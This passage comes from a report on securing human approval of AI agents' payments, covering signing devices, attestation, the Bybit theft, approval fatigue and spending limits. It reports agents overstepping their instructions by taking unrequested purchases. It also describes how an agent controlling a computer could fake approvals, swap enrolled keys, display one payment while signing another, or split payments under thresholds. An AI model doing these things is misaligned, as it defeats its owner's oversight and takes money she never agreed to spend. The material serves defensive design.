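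For requests without a registered hash, Sambrook and Sovio therefore rely on asking a person. With that rule on, none of another 60 attacks succeeded, but no person judged any of them. The requests timed out, which the system counts as a refusal. The result shows that the system holds suspicious requests for approval, but not whether someone looking at the screen would have recognized the fraud.

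The protections add little delay when nobody has to respond. With the hash check but no filter, a signature took about 10 milliseconds on a software stand-in for the keystore and 350 milliseconds on a real TPM. Both are much shorter than Ledger's two-second hold. The filter added about a second. When 20 agents shared the TPM, however, signatures took 31 seconds on average and 67 of 100 requests failed, mostly because sessions or quotas had run out before the TPM finished.

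The study has limits for anyone protecting money. The researchers tested document signing, not payments, and ran the attacks on the software stand-in. The first four layers are programs in front of the chip, and the researchers assumed the attacker did not control the operating system. They warn operators never to let ordinary tools on the same machine share the agent's key, because a Git command could then get a signature without passing any checks.

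### Committing to an invoice in advance

Sambrook and Sovio suggest that a person could commit to a payment's amount and recipient before an agent reads the invoice. Suppose a homeowner owes a roofer 1,800 dollars. She checks the roofer's account number against the contract she signed, then registers the hash of a payment of exactly 1,800 dollars to that account.

The next morning, her agent reads an email from an attacker posing as the roofer, who says the account has changed to one ending in 9026. The agent believes it and drafts a payment to that account. The hashes differ, so the system refuses the payment without asking her.

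She has to register the hash of the payment, not of the invoice file. Otherwise the agent could open the correct invoice and still send the money to the wrong account. The hash must leave out details she can't know in advance, such as the network fee, but any other difference stops the payment. If the roofer adds 40 dollars for a gutter, the payment can't go through until she approves the new amount.

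Now suppose she has only told the agent to pay any bills it finds. There is no hash to compare, and a second language model would be unlikely to flag a payment to a roofer. The system has to get her approval, as Ledger's design does for every payment. Her device shows 1,800 dollars going to the account ending in 9026, which is accurate but doesn't tell her who owns the account. To catch the fraud, she still has to find the contract and compare the numbers, this time while the agent waits.

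Committing in advance lets her make that comparison when it suits her, but it doesn't correct wrong payment details. If she had copied the account number from the forged email, the payment to the thief would have matched the hash and been approved. On a blockchain, she may not need a separate hash. If her wallet separates signing from broadcasting, she could sign the exact payment on her device and leave the agent to send it when the roof is finished. The agent could send it too early or not at all, but the network would reject any version with a different amount or recipient.

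## Which devices can prove that a person approved

A bank or wallet company that receives a signed payment can check that the signature matches a public key, but it can't tell from this check whether the owner pressed the button on a signing device. The matching private key could be in a hardware signer, in a file on the agent's computer, or in a program that the agent wrote itself.

In October 2026, Breckenridge and colleagues published a formal account of what a company needs before it can treat a signature as a person's approval. They call approval inalienable if the agent cannot take the decision away from the person, even when it controls the person's computer. Their account explains why emailed codes gave Circle's customers so little protection, and it rules out some hardware sold for approving agents' actions.

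### The parties and the two requirements

The model has four parties. A person wants to control what the agent does. The agent's computer is the machine the person normally works on, and the agent may have taken it over completely. A service, such as a bank, carries out actions and decides which need approval. The trusted device is anything outside the agent's control that works as designed. It is usually hardware, but a bank branch would also count.

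Every message between the person and the service passes through either the agent's computer or the trusted device. The agent can read, change, delay or discard any message that passes through its computer. In this model, the service is honest and carries out exactly the action it has approval for.

Before any approvals, the service enrolls the person, which normally means that it records a public key. For each later action, it receives a proof, normally a signature, and checks it against that key. Breckenridge and colleagues set two requirements for this process:

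- **Completeness:** if everyone follows the procedure and nobody interferes, the service accepts an action that the person approves.
- **Approval-binding:** whatever the agent does, the service accepts a proof for an action only if the person saw a request for that exact action and approved it.

Completeness rules out a bank that refuses every payment, which would never accept a forged approval but would be useless. Approval-binding prevents the agent from using a person's approval of one payment to authorize another, even if the agent has opened both requests at once.

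Approval in this sense doesn't require good judgment, and the agent can even choose which requests the person agrees to. If the agent persuades her to approve a payment to a thief, the process has still worked as long as she sees the correct amount and account.

### Without a trusted device, the agent can imitate the person

According to Theorem 4 in the paper, no process can meet both requirements if every message between the person and the service passes through the agent's computer.

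Suppose a bank asks an account owner to approve payments through her computer, which shows her the bank's messages and sends back her responses. Now suppose the agent runs a program that intercepts the messages before she sees them and responds as she would if she were approving the payment. The bank receives the same responses it would get from her, so if it accepts her real approval, it must also accept the forged one.

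Extra steps don't prove that a person approved, because the agent can click through a second dialog, wait out a ten-minute delay, or copy a code from an email that arrives on the computer it is using. Even an owner who could do cryptography in her head couldn't prove her approval, because she would have no secret that the agent hadn't already seen.

The theorem assumes that nobody starts with a secret, so it doesn't cover a password that the owner chose on a clean computer years ago. But that password protects her only until she types it on the agent's computer. The agent can then save it for later, or use it at once to approve a different payment from the one on the screen.

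The theorem also assumes that the agent fully controls the computer, which many agents don't. It rules out a guarantee that a person approved, but a bank can still get some benefit from a dialog or an emailed code if the agent is confined or well-behaved.

### Two links to secure

A trusted device is necessary but not enough, because the agent may be able to impersonate the owner to the device or the device to the bank.

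The second kind of fraud can happen when the owner sets up the device. She plugs it in, and the bank asks for its public key. The agent discards the device's reply, generates its own key pair and sends the bank the new public key instead. The bank records the agent's key as the owner's. The agent can then approve any payment, and the bank never checks anything the real device signs.

Theorem 7 states exactly when a process can meet both requirements. It is possible if and only if both of these links are secure:

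- **Between person and device:** the person can send the device something that the agent cannot forge, or the device can show the person something that the agent cannot read.
- **Between device and service:** the device can send the service something that the agent cannot forge, or the service can send the device something that the agent cannot read.

Each link needs protection in only one direction. For example, a device with a private screen but no buttons can show the owner a payment together with a new random code, say 7316, and she can approve by typing the code on the agent's computer. The agent then sees the code, but the device accepts it only for the payment it was displayed with. If she doesn't want the payment, she doesn't type the code, so the agent can't learn it.

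Secrecy can also secure the link to the bank. If the bank can send the device a secret that the agent cannot read, the device can use it to sign its public key. The bank can then check the signature to confirm that the key came from the right device. Breckenridge and colleagues prove that either way of enrolling works with either way of approving.

### Screens, buttons and keys

Whether a device can prove that a person approved an action depends on its screen and controls. A trusted display is a screen whose contents the agent's computer cannot fake or alter, such as a hardware wallet's own screen. A browser window doesn't qualify, because an agent can copy it pixel for pixel. Emails and text messages don't qualify either, because an attacker can easily forge the sender.

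The software must also be unable to operate the controls. It usually can't press physical buttons, but it can often operate a phone's touchscreen, because phone agents commonly use accessibility services, which let one app read another app's screen and tap its buttons.

Pressing a button tells the device only "yes". If the device shows "400 dollars to account 9026" on a trusted display, the yes applies to that payment. If only the agent's computer shows the payment, the agent can show one payment and submit another. A keypad can make up for a missing screen because the owner can type the recipient and amount into the device, though few people would want to type a 42-character Ethereum address.

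Ledger's *Hardware architecture* explains that the secure element has no inputs or outputs of its own, so a microcontroller connects it to the screen and buttons. Breckenridge and colleagues still count the Ledger Nano X's screen as trusted, because the secure element checks the microcontroller's firmware each time the device starts. They report that on the larger Flex and Stax, the secure element controls the touchscreen directly.

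The link to the service depends on attestation, a signed statement, traceable to a manufacturer, that a key was made and is held in a given kind of device. Ledger describes how its devices produce one:

1. In the factory, each device generates its own key pair. Ledger signs the public key and stores the resulting certificate on the device. Ledger never learns the private key.
2. Later, the device can generate a separate attestation key and sign it with the factory key.
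3. An app on the device can ask the operating system to sign a message with the attestation key. The operating system includes a fingerprint of the app in what it signs.
4. The service follows the signatures back from the message to the attestation key, then to the device and finally to Ledger.

The app's fingerprint matters because the apps on a Ledger device control what it displays and signs. A badly written or malicious app could sign payments without showing them. A bank that has the fingerprint of an approved app can refuse signatures from any other app.

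Ledger also says attestation protects against tampering between its warehouse and the customer. Attestation should expose a counterfeit device or one with replaced firmware, but it might not expose the spyware implants that thieves hid in genuine Ledgers in South-east Asia. An implant next to the secure element doesn't change the element's keys, so the device would presumably still pass the check.

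When people enroll devices online, the agent may control the computer they use. Attestation solves this problem, but a bank could also avoid it by reading the public key from the customer's device at a branch, or by registering each device before handing it out.

### Weak and strong approval

Attestation can show that a device made a key, but the owner may be able to copy that key off the device. Most Ledger apps sign with keys derived from a recovery seed, a list of words that the owner writes down when setting up the device. She can use these words to restore her accounts if she loses the device, but anyone else who has them can recreate the same keys in ordinary software.

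Breckenridge and colleagues distinguish weak approval, which protects an owner who wants to keep the agent out, from strong approval, which holds even if the owner tries to let the agent in.

Suppose a company requires its treasurer to approve every transfer above 10,000 dollars, and she does so on a hardware signer whose key is derived from a list of recovery words. After a few weeks of interruptions, she types those words into a software wallet that the agent can use. The agent now approves the transfers, and the company still receives valid signatures. If 50,000 dollars goes missing, the signature doesn't show whether she or the agent approved the transfer, so she could have approved it herself and blamed the agent.

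If nobody can extract the key from the device, a signature shows that somebody operated the device. The owner may have pressed the button without reading the screen, but she cannot claim that the agent signed on its own. She could still lend the device to a colleague. The only way to stop the colleague from approving is for the device to check the owner's fingerprint or another biometric at every approval.

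An owner protecting her own savings normally needs only weak approval, since she has no reason to deceive herself. Strong approval is useful to an employer, a bank or a regulator that would otherwise have to rely on someone else's word. Breckenridge and colleagues suggest that it could help companies show compliance with laws such as the EU's AI Act, which requires human oversight without specifying how to prove it. They acknowledge that it would be evidence that a person approved, but not that the person was paying attention. Strong approval also prevents the owner from copying her key, so she cannot restore it from a list of words.

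### How existing devices compare

Breckenridge and colleagues checked devices and login methods against both links. The table gives their verdicts on six of them.

| Device or method | Link between person and device | Link between device and service | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIDO2 security key without a screen | Fails: the touch is real, but only the agent's computer describes the action | Works: the key is attested and cannot leave the device | No inalienable approval |
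| Ledger with a seed-derived key | Works: it has its own screen and controls | Works only if the owner keeps the seed from the agent | Weak |
| Ledger with a non-extractable key | Works: it has its own screen and controls | Works: the key is attested and cannot leave the device | Strong |
| Wultra Talisman | Works: it shows the action and takes a PIN on its own keypad | Works: the key is attested and cannot leave the device | Strong |
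| Authenticator app with six-digit codes | Fails: the code fits any action, and the person types it on the agent's computer | Fails: the agent can copy the app's secret during setup | No inalienable approval |
| Emailed code | Fails: an agent with access to the inbox can read and enter it | Fails: no device holds a key | No inalienable approval |

The verdict on security keys is the most surprising, because companies now market them as a way to prove that a person approved an action. These keys use FIDO2, a login standard in which a website sends a random challenge and the key signs it after a touch. The best known are YubiKeys, which plug into a USB port. On 21 July 2026, their maker, Yubico, released firmware version 5.8, which includes preview support for signing things other than logins. Yubico says that organizations using AI agents need "dynamic verification of human intent" and that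 the new version helps provide it. Tech Times' *YubiKey 5.8 ships hardware-backed authorization for AI agent workflows* goes further, claiming that a touch proves that "a human consciously authorized that specific action".

A YubiKey has no screen, and a firmware update can't add one, so the owner has to rely on another device to see what the key is signing. Suppose the agent's computer displays a 40-dollar payment to a bookshop but sends the key a 4,000-dollar payment to a thief. When the owner touches the key, it signs the larger payment. The bank then has proof that somebody touched the key and that the key signed those exact details, but not that the owner saw them.

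Airlock, whose login software lets banks use FIDO2 keys to approve transactions, gives its customers much the same warning. Its *Transaction Approval with FIDO2* explains that any change to the transaction changes the signature, but that FIDO2 can't show the transaction to the person signing. Airlock therefore doesn't claim that people sign what they see, and it warns that the method doesn't protect against malware in the browser. The company sells this feature, so it has little reason to exaggerate the weakness.

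A screenless key still limits the agent. If every payment needs a touch, the agent cannot empty an account overnight while the key is in a drawer. It has to wait until the owner expects to approve something, then substitute its own payment.

A second screen could help the person check what they are approving. Naveen Kaul of IBM Consulting describes a design, published with Yubico, in which the login company Auth0 sends the decision maker a separate request such as "Approve $500,000 transfer to Vendor X". The YubiKey then confirms who is responding. If the decision maker reads the request on a device that the agent doesn't control, the agent can't easily misrepresent the transfer. The bank would still have to trust Auth0 to connect the text the person read with the touch on the key.

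The Talisman also uses FIDO2, but it has a screen. The bank writes the payment details into the challenge, and the token displays them and signs only after the customer enters a PIN on its keypad. The Paypers' *Wultra launches Talisman personal identity device* describes a two-line display, which has room for an amount and an account number but not for much explanation. Banks and other companies issue the Talisman to their own customers, so an individual with an AI agent may not be able to get one that works with her bank.

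### What Ledger's hardware could do and what its apps do

The two Ledger verdicts describe what the hardware could support. Breckenridge and colleagues point out that a developer would first have to write an app that receives an action from the service, displays it and signs it with the attestation key after the owner approves. Ledger's shipped apps don't do this.

Ledger's Security Key app comes closest to proving that a person approved, because it turns the device into a FIDO2 key with a screen. According to Ledger's *Strengthen The Security Of Your Accounts With WebAuthn*, the screen can show the web domain of the service asking for a login. But an owner who used the app to confirm a bank payment might see only her bank's domain, not the amount.

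Ledger's *Security Key* recommends the app to developers as "one of the most direct ways to enforce a human-in-the-loop requirement". But the requirement covers only the login, not the payments an agent makes during that session.

Ordinary crypto payments on a Ledger still have the protection described earlier, even though the wallet apps don't attest to their keys. An account's blockchain address comes from its public key. If the owner checks the address on the device's screen before she moves money into the account, she knows that the device has the matching private key. The network accepts only signatures from that key, so it doesn't need to check what kind of device made them. Attestation is necessary when someone other than the owner needs proof that the key is on the device.

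### Approval apps on phones

Some authenticator apps ask the user to approve a request instead of displaying a code. Breckenridge and colleagues examined one of these, Duo Mobile, which can describe an action on the phone and require a fingerprint. They couldn't inspect its code, so they assumed that it signs the action it displays. Even then, the app can't prove that a person approved, because the activation code that connects a phone to an account appears on the computer, where an agent could use it to enroll its own key. An unofficial program has already enrolled in place of the genuine app.

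If Duo rejected keys without attestation, displayed the exact text and reported every decision honestly, its Android app would provide strong approval for a service that trusts Duo. But the service receives only a message that the user allowed the request, so it can't check these things itself or show a third party a signed approval.

World, which issues digital credentials to people who have scanned their irises, offers a software package that lets people approve agents' actions. In the published version, the agent writes the description that the person reads, so it could describe a transfer to a thief as a refund. The package also doesn't check that the proof it receives is for the requested action. The person confirms with a tap on the screen, which software can imitate. World can also ask for a live selfie, but the agent's computer can leave out that request and report that the check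 succeeded. A draft change to World's system would fix some of these problems by having the phone's hardware sign a statement that a biometric check took place.

### Countersign

Breckenridge and colleagues built a prototype, Countersign, to show that an ordinary phone can provide strong approval. It works in four steps:

1. The app generates a key in the phone's secure hardware. It sends the service the public key, along with evidence from Google or Apple that a genuine copy of the app made it.
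2. When an action needs approval, the app displays its exact text.
3. The owner confirms with a fingerprint or face scan. The sensor sends its reading straight to secure hardware, so an agent can't imitate it in software.
4. The key signs the text on the screen, and the service checks the signature before it acts.

The program's core is about 800 lines of code for the service and 150 for each phone app. The researchers conclude that companies such as Duo already have most of the parts and could add a similar mode.

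A phone's screen is less trustworthy than a hardware wallet's because phone apps rely on the operating system to display their text correctly. Countersign stops other Android apps from drawing over its approval screen, and iOS doesn't let apps do this at all, but neither protection works if an attacker controls the operating system. An earlier Android feature avoided this problem by having secure hardware draw the prompt and sign what it displayed, but Google deprecated it because few developers used it and it was costly to maintain.

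Countersign relies on Google and Apple to vouch for the phone. Google can tell the service whether an Android phone has an unmodified operating system, and Countersign repeats this check at every approval. The check examines the system's state when the phone started, so it can miss an attack that happened since then. A Google outage would block new enrollments and presumably approvals that need a fresh check.

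The iPhone version has larger gaps. Apple confirms that the app and the device are genuine, but not that the operating system is intact. If an attacker took over an iPhone two months after enrollment, the service couldn't detect it. Apple also doesn't let an app require Face ID for the key that Apple attests to. Countersign gets around this by creating another key that does require Face ID and using the attested key to vouch for it. The service then has to trust the app's claim that the new key requires Face ID, whereas on Android the secure hardware itself reports the biometric requirement.

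Breckenridge and colleagues state these assumptions but rate both versions as strong approval, which seems generous for the iPhone. Strong approval is supposed to hold even when the owner wants to let the agent approve things, and the owner is the person best placed to jailbreak her own phone, which means removing Apple's restrictions on its software. She could then alter the app to vouch for a key that doesn't require Face ID and give the agent access to that key, and the service would receive the same evidence as before.

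### What the model leaves out

The theorems assume that the service has already decided what needs approval. If a bank requires approval only for payments above 1,000 dollars, the agent can make ten payments of 900 dollars without approval, even if the approval device is perfect.

They also don't address replay, in which the agent resubmits an old approval. If the owner signs the words "pay 900 dollars to the landlord", the agent could present the same signature the next day. The service can prevent this by giving each request a unique number, as blockchains do.

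An agent that controls the computer can deliver approvals out of order even if each one has a unique number. Suppose the owner approves a transfer of 5,000 dollars from savings to her current account, followed by a tax payment of the same amount. The agent can hold back the transfer and deliver only the tax payment, which overdraws the account without her having agreed to an overdraft.

The researchers assume that an agent cannot physically operate a device. An owner could give it a way to do so by building a small motorized finger to press "approve" on a hardware wallet. The researchers consider the need to build one a significant barrier, and they argue that an owner who did so could hardly claim that the agent acted without her knowledge. A device that checks a fingerprint would be harder to automate this way.

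Finally, the model does not measure whether people read what they approve. The proofs assume that a person has seen any request shown on a trusted display. An owner who approves 200 payments a day without looking at the screen therefore meets the formal definition of approval every time.

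## What the person sees and how often they are asked

A device that passes every formal test still depends on the person holding it. That person may approve a request they can't understand from what the screen shows, or may get so many requests that they stop reading them.

### Why a payment can look like noise

A plain transfer has only a few details, and a hardware signer can display all of them. But many blockchain transactions are calls to a contract, a program stored on the blockchain that can swap tokens, make loans or control an account. A call is a long string of characters. The first eight identify the function to run, and the rest are its inputs. A standard token transfer, for example, starts with "a9059cbb". If an agent swaps 1,000 USDC, the amount in the call is 1,000,000,000, because USDC amounts are in millionths of a dollar.

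A signer can't translate the string without a description of the contract. If it shows only the raw characters, an owner who approves them is blind signing, which means approving a transaction without the device showing its effect in readable form. The agent can explain the call in its chat window, but then the owner is relying on the program that the device was supposed to check. Even without an attacker, an agent that has misread the contract's documentation will probably make the same mistake in its explanation as in its draft.

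### The Bybit theft

Blind signing led to what was then the largest cryptocurrency theft on record, with no AI agent involved. On 21 February 2025, Ben Zhou, chief executive of the exchange Bybit, and two other executives had to approve a transfer of ether between two company accounts. The transfer looked routine, according to *A $1.5 billion hack* (2025), a New York Times story carried by the Oman Observer. Half an hour after Zhou approved it, his chief financial officer called to say that all the ether was gone.

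Bybit kept the ether in a smart account made by the wallet company Safe, and moving it took three signatures. The executives checked the transfer on Safe's web page, and Zhou signed on a Ledger device. But attackers had broken into a Safe developer's computer and, according to Finance Magnates' *Bybit $1.4 Billion Breach Linked to Safe Wallet Vulnerability, Investigation Finds*, had altered the page's code on 19 February. Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025), in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, worked out what the altered code did:

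1. It displayed the transfer that Bybit intended.
2. When a signer confirmed, it sent a different call to the signing device.
3. After the device had signed, it restored the original details, so the next signer also saw a normal transfer.

Once they had three signatures, the attackers submitted the call to the network themselves. It ran a function named "transfer" in the attackers' own contract, with an amount of zero. The function replaced the program that controlled Bybit's account with one the attackers had written, and they then emptied the account. CertiK's *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis* estimates the loss at $1.46 billion, including more than 401,000 ether. The FBI attributed the theft to North Korea in *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025).

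Two hours after the theft, Zhou said in a livestream that Safe's page had shown the correct details and that he hadn't checked the data on his Ledger before signing. Checking the data might not have helped. Rivas and colleagues, who didn't know exactly which devices the signers had used, reconstructed what the screens could have shown. Some hardware wallets would have displayed an unfamiliar destination, a long string of characters and an "operation" value of 1, where an ordinary ether transfer has 0. A value of 1 makes the account run another contract's code with the account's own authority, but Bybit had made a legitimate transaction with that value a month earlier. On other devices, the signer would have had to approve data that the device couldn't display.

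Ledger's *Learning From The Bybit/Safe Attack* (2025) notes that the attackers never obtained the private keys. The hardware worked as built. The devices signed the data they received after a person approved it, which gave the network three valid signatures. Like Safe's page, an agent's computer could show the owner one transaction and send the device another, so a hardware signer protects her only if she can understand the device's own screen and reads it.

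Ledger, which sells a custody system for companies, claims that the system would have made a similar attack impossible. Part of its argument is persuasive, because the system can restrict an account to approved destinations, and that restriction works even if nobody reads a screen.

### Turning a call into a sentence

With clear signing, the wallet describes a transaction in readable terms, such as "Swap 1,000 USDC for at least 0.42 WETH" (WETH is a token version of ether). Ledger proposed a standard for these descriptions, ERC-7730. *Clear Signing* (Bruikman, 2026) announced its launch as an open standard on 12 May, with the Ethereum Foundation as the neutral host.

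Each contract needs a description file. *Add clear signing to your protocol with ERC-7730*, a guide for developers, divides the file into three sections. One lists the addresses where the contract runs, so wallets apply the description only to calls sent there. Another names the project behind the contract. The last gives each function a readable name and specifies how the wallet displays its inputs. For a swap, the wallet might label the first input "Send" and look up the token's decimal places to show 1,000,000,000 as "1,000 USDC".

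In the Bybit case, the attackers gave their function the same name as an ordinary token transfer. If the file had been tied to an address, their three-day-old contract wouldn't have inherited a real token's description, and a wallet would have had no trusted text to show for that part of the call. A missing description protects owners only if they treat it as a reason to stop, which they are unlikely to do if descriptions are often missing.

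Anyone can write a description and submit it to the foundation's registry. Automatic checks compare the description with the contract's published interface, and the maintainers screen for malicious entries. According to the guide, inclusion is neither an audit nor an endorsement. Auditors can separately sign a statement that a description is accurate, under the companion standard ERC-8176. Each wallet company decides which registries and auditors to trust, so an owner who reads "Swap" on the screen is trusting that decision as well as the person who wrote the description.

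An accurate description can also become wrong if the contract is a proxy, which keeps the same address when the program behind it changes. Ledger says its clear signing now detects proxies and simulates the call to find the program it will reach.

Adoption was at an early stage in 2026. Bruikman says several wallet makers, including Trezor and MetaMask, contributed to the project, but only encourages wallets to adopt the standard and doesn't say how many contracts it covers. Coin Insider's *Ethereum Foundation Launches “Clear Signing” Standard to Replace Unreadable Transaction Approvals* reported that adoption had no mandatory timeline. The owner of an agent that used many contracts might not get readable text for all of them.

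Some evidence suggests that such text would help. Qin and Duan (2026), in *What I Sign Is Not What I See*, showed 30 people, most of them experienced, simulated requests from MetaMask, a software wallet. Thirteen would have signed an ordinary spending request, thirteen a request from a suspicious contract, and twelve a phishing request. In a later test with 128 people, those who saw plain-language explanations and risk cues identified risky requests more accurately than those who used an ordinary wallet screen. Qin and Duan built the explanation tool themselves, and people in a test probably read more carefully than an owner facing the fortieth request of the day.

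### How often people say yes

Approval fatigue is the loss of attention that comes from answering too many requests. The idea is older than AI agents. Qin and Duan cite earlier work on a "compliance budget", which treats attention to security as a limited resource that people also need for other things.

The most extensive data on agents comes from Anthropic, whose coding agent, Claude Code, traditionally asked for approval before running commands or changing files. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these prompts, and *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) put the figure at 97%. Neither figure proves that users were careless, because a careful user would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless.

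In a more informative experiment, described in the August post, a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Fatigue could explain why the share of dangerous commands that testers caught fell from 17% to 5%, but not why they missed about five out of six near the start. Asking less often would therefore solve only part of the problem.

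Anthropic used the study to justify replacing most prompts with its own automated check, so it had an interest in the result. The testers also had no code of their own to lose, and a computer command is harder to judge than an amount and a name. An owner protecting her savings would probably do better than 13.6%, though we can't tell from the study how much better.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested a situation closer to household payments. People with no professional software background supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. The 34 people who decided on every action approved 40% of the unrequested ones. Twelve approved $12 travel insurance, and 11 approved a $25 airport lounge pass. They took about eight seconds per decision.

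Some participants may have wanted the insurance, and none spent real money. But the study took about 11 minutes, which left little time for fatigue to build up. A second group of 44 people had help from a language model, which let eight harmless actions through and referred the other ten, including all seven unrequested actions, to the participant. This group saw fewer prompts but still approved 46% of the unrequested actions.

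A third group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which postponed most decisions until the assistant asked. They then approved 67% of the unrequested actions they were asked about, more than either of the other groups. This may be partly because they never saw actions they had already ruled out.

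Outside experiments, many people turn the prompts off. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks, according to Anthropic. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and files. Automatic approval played a part in 80 of them and uninformative prompts in 31. The paper concludes that frequent, unhelpful prompts push people to allow everything, so unreadable requests also make fatigue worse. An owner can't turn off the button press that a hardware signer requires, but she can move her money to a software wallet that the agent controls, which has much the same effect as turning off the prompts.

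Wallet companies should also be careful about inferring trust from past approvals. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, argues that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to finish rather than growing trust. A wallet that raised an agent's limit after 50 approvals in a row might do so when the owner was just tired of being asked.

### Fifty minutes of reading

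Suppose an agent makes 200 payments a day. Its owner would spend 50 minutes reading them at 15 seconds each, or about 27 minutes at the eight-second pace of Yan's participants. Even if she read nothing, the two-second hold on a Ledger touchscreen would add up to nearly seven minutes. Over a 16-hour day, a request would interrupt her about every five minutes.

The usual approach is to ask the person only about payments above a certain amount. To see how many requests this avoids, suppose that 150 of the 200 payments are for 2 dollars, 40 are for 30 dollars, nine are for 150 dollars and one is for 2,000 dollars. The last column shows how much an attacker could take by making 200 payments exactly at the threshold.

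| Payments that need approval | Requests a day | Reading time | Normal spending without approval (dollars) | Most an attacker could take in 200 payments without approval (dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 200 | 50 minutes | 0 | 0 |
| Above 10 dollars | 50 | 12.5 minutes | 300 | 2,000 |
| Above 100 dollars | 10 | 2.5 minutes | 1,500 | 20,000 |
| Above 1,000 dollars | 1 | 15 seconds | 2,850 | 200,000 |

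A threshold of 10 dollars saves three-quarters of the reading and lets only 300 dollars of normal spending through unseen. Raising it further saves less additional time and exposes much more money, because a threshold doesn't limit the number of payments. The owner also needs a limit on the total. If the account blocks payments beyond 1,500 dollars a day without approval, she can keep the 100-dollar threshold and read for two and a half minutes, while the most an attacker can take falls from 20,000 dollars a day to 1,500.

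Neither limit catches small purchases that the owner doesn't want. About a third of the people who reviewed every action in Yan's study bought the insurance or the lounge pass. With a $100 threshold, the agent would have bought both for everyone.

### Making requests worth reading

Amount alone is a poor measure of risk. The call that gave away Bybit's account had an amount of zero, so a system that required approval only for large sums would have let it through without a prompt. Better risk tiers would require the most careful approval for any change in who controls the account, whatever the amount, and would treat a first payment to a new recipient as riskier than the monthly rent. *Let the Agent Do It?* similarly suggests extra confirmation for actions that are hard to undo. AgentBee uses a simple version of these tiers, with a tap for routine actions and a hold for serious ones.

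Batching replaces many small requests with one larger one. Anthropic found that users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval but only 3% of individual permission requests. People may well read a plan more closely, but they may also reject it because they prefer another approach rather than because they spotted a danger. If the agent's 200 daily payments go to 12 recipients, the owner could review a list with one line per recipient in three minutes. The payments would have to wait for her review, and a thief's account might be easier to miss in the list than on a separate screen. The list would also have to appear on the signing device, because the agent's computer could leave out a line.

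For large transfers, Trail of Bits' *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025) recommends a time-lock, a rule in the account's program that delays a transfer after approval. A delay helps only if someone uses it to check the transaction. The Bybit theft came to light after the ether had left, so a time-lock alone would have delayed the discovery as well as the loss. But the signatures passed through Safe's systems, where others could see them, before the attackers used them. Rivas and colleagues suggest that an internal program could have checked the transaction against Bybit's own rules. A delay would have given that program time to alert someone. It would also hold up urgent payments, such as a trade that has to happen within minutes.

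Adding reviewers helps if they make their mistakes independently. If each catches 13.6% of dangerous requests, as Anthropic's testers did, three independent reviewers would together catch about 35%. The second and third may add nothing if all three rely on the same altered web page, as Bybit's executives did.

A program can serve as the second reviewer. In Anthropic's experiment, the automated check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%. The testers caught only six that it had missed, so the two together would have stopped 943, or just under 90%. The check did less well on 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions, missing 17% of them. Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the check had identified the danger but was wrong about what the user had agreed to. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves.

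It also matters whether the program can block an action or only flag it. The model in Yan's study flagged every unrequested action, but participants still approved nearly half of them. Anthropic's check can block an action on its own. For payments, a sensible arrangement would let the program refuse a draft before it reaches the device but never sign one, so its mistakes could delay a payment but not authorize it. On ordinary coding work, Anthropic's check wrongly blocked 0.4% of actions. At that rate, it would wrongly stop about one of the 200 payments a day.

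An independent program can also explain a transaction to the person signing it. Buterin's proposal for large transfers included simulating the result, but a simulation is useful only if it runs on the data the device will sign. In October 2024, attackers took about 50 million dollars from Radiant Capital, another crypto company, with a similar swap. CertiK reports that simulations didn't reveal the swap, presumably because they tested the harmless transaction shown on the screen.

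Trail of Bits recommends running a verification program on a separate, secure computer. The program computes the transaction's fingerprint, and the signer compares it, character by character, with the one on the hardware wallet. If they match, the explanation on the separate computer describes the transaction the device is about to sign. An Ethereum fingerprint is 64 characters long. If each comparison takes a minute, checking all 200 payments would take more than three hours, while checking only the 2,000-dollar payment would take a minute.

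## Spending limits that only a hardware key can change

An owner who has no time to check 200 payments a day can check one spending policy instead. She reads the limits, such as 500 dollars a day, on her signing device and signs them once. The agent then pays on its own within those limits, and she has to use the device again to approve any payment outside them or to raise them.

If changing the spending limits didn't require the hardware key, the agent could set its own. Circle's wallet had caps, but Breckenridge and colleagues found that agents could raise them with an emailed code. *AESP* (2026), a proposed payment protocol for AI agents, requires a person to authorize changes that broaden an agent's permissions. A change that only tightens them could take effect without the key, since the worst it can do is block a legitimate payment.

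Whom the owner has to trust depends on whether the policy is enforced by the account itself, the machine that signs payments, or a program between the agent and its credentials.

### Limits in a smart account

Base's *Spend Permissions* documents a program that works with the crypto exchange Coinbase's smart wallet. The owner signs a short list of fields, which for an agent might look like this:

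| Field | Example | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Spender | The agent's address | No other address can use the permission |
| Token | USDC | The agent cannot draw any other asset |
| Allowance | 500,000,000 | 500 dollars per period, in millionths of a dollar |
| Period | 86,400 | The allowance resets after this many seconds, or one day |
| Start and end | Two times a week apart | The permission works only between them |

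A mistake in a policy can cost more than a mistake in one payment, because the agent can exploit it repeatedly. If a daily limit of 500 USDC were set with a period of 8,640 seconds instead of 86,400, the allowance would reset ten times a day and the agent could spend 5,000 USDC. The owner therefore needs a device that shows "500 USDC a day" instead of the raw numbers. She should also consider who chose the numbers, since it may have been the agent. MetaMask lets an AI agent request its own permission, which the user can review and, if the request allows it, change.

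Base's permission has no field for the final recipient. The program moves the tokens to the spender, so an agent could draw 500 dollars to its own address and then send the money anywhere. To restrict recipients, the owner can give the agent a session key and have the account check every payment against that key's rules.

Buterin, Weiss and colleagues (2021), in *EIP-4337*, proposed a standard sequence for such checks, which developers now call ERC-4337. Suppose an agent with a session key wants to pay a data seller 40 USDC:

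1. The agent's program describes the payment in a structure called a UserOperation and signs it with the session key.
2. The program sends the operation to a waiting pool, separate from the pool for ordinary transactions.
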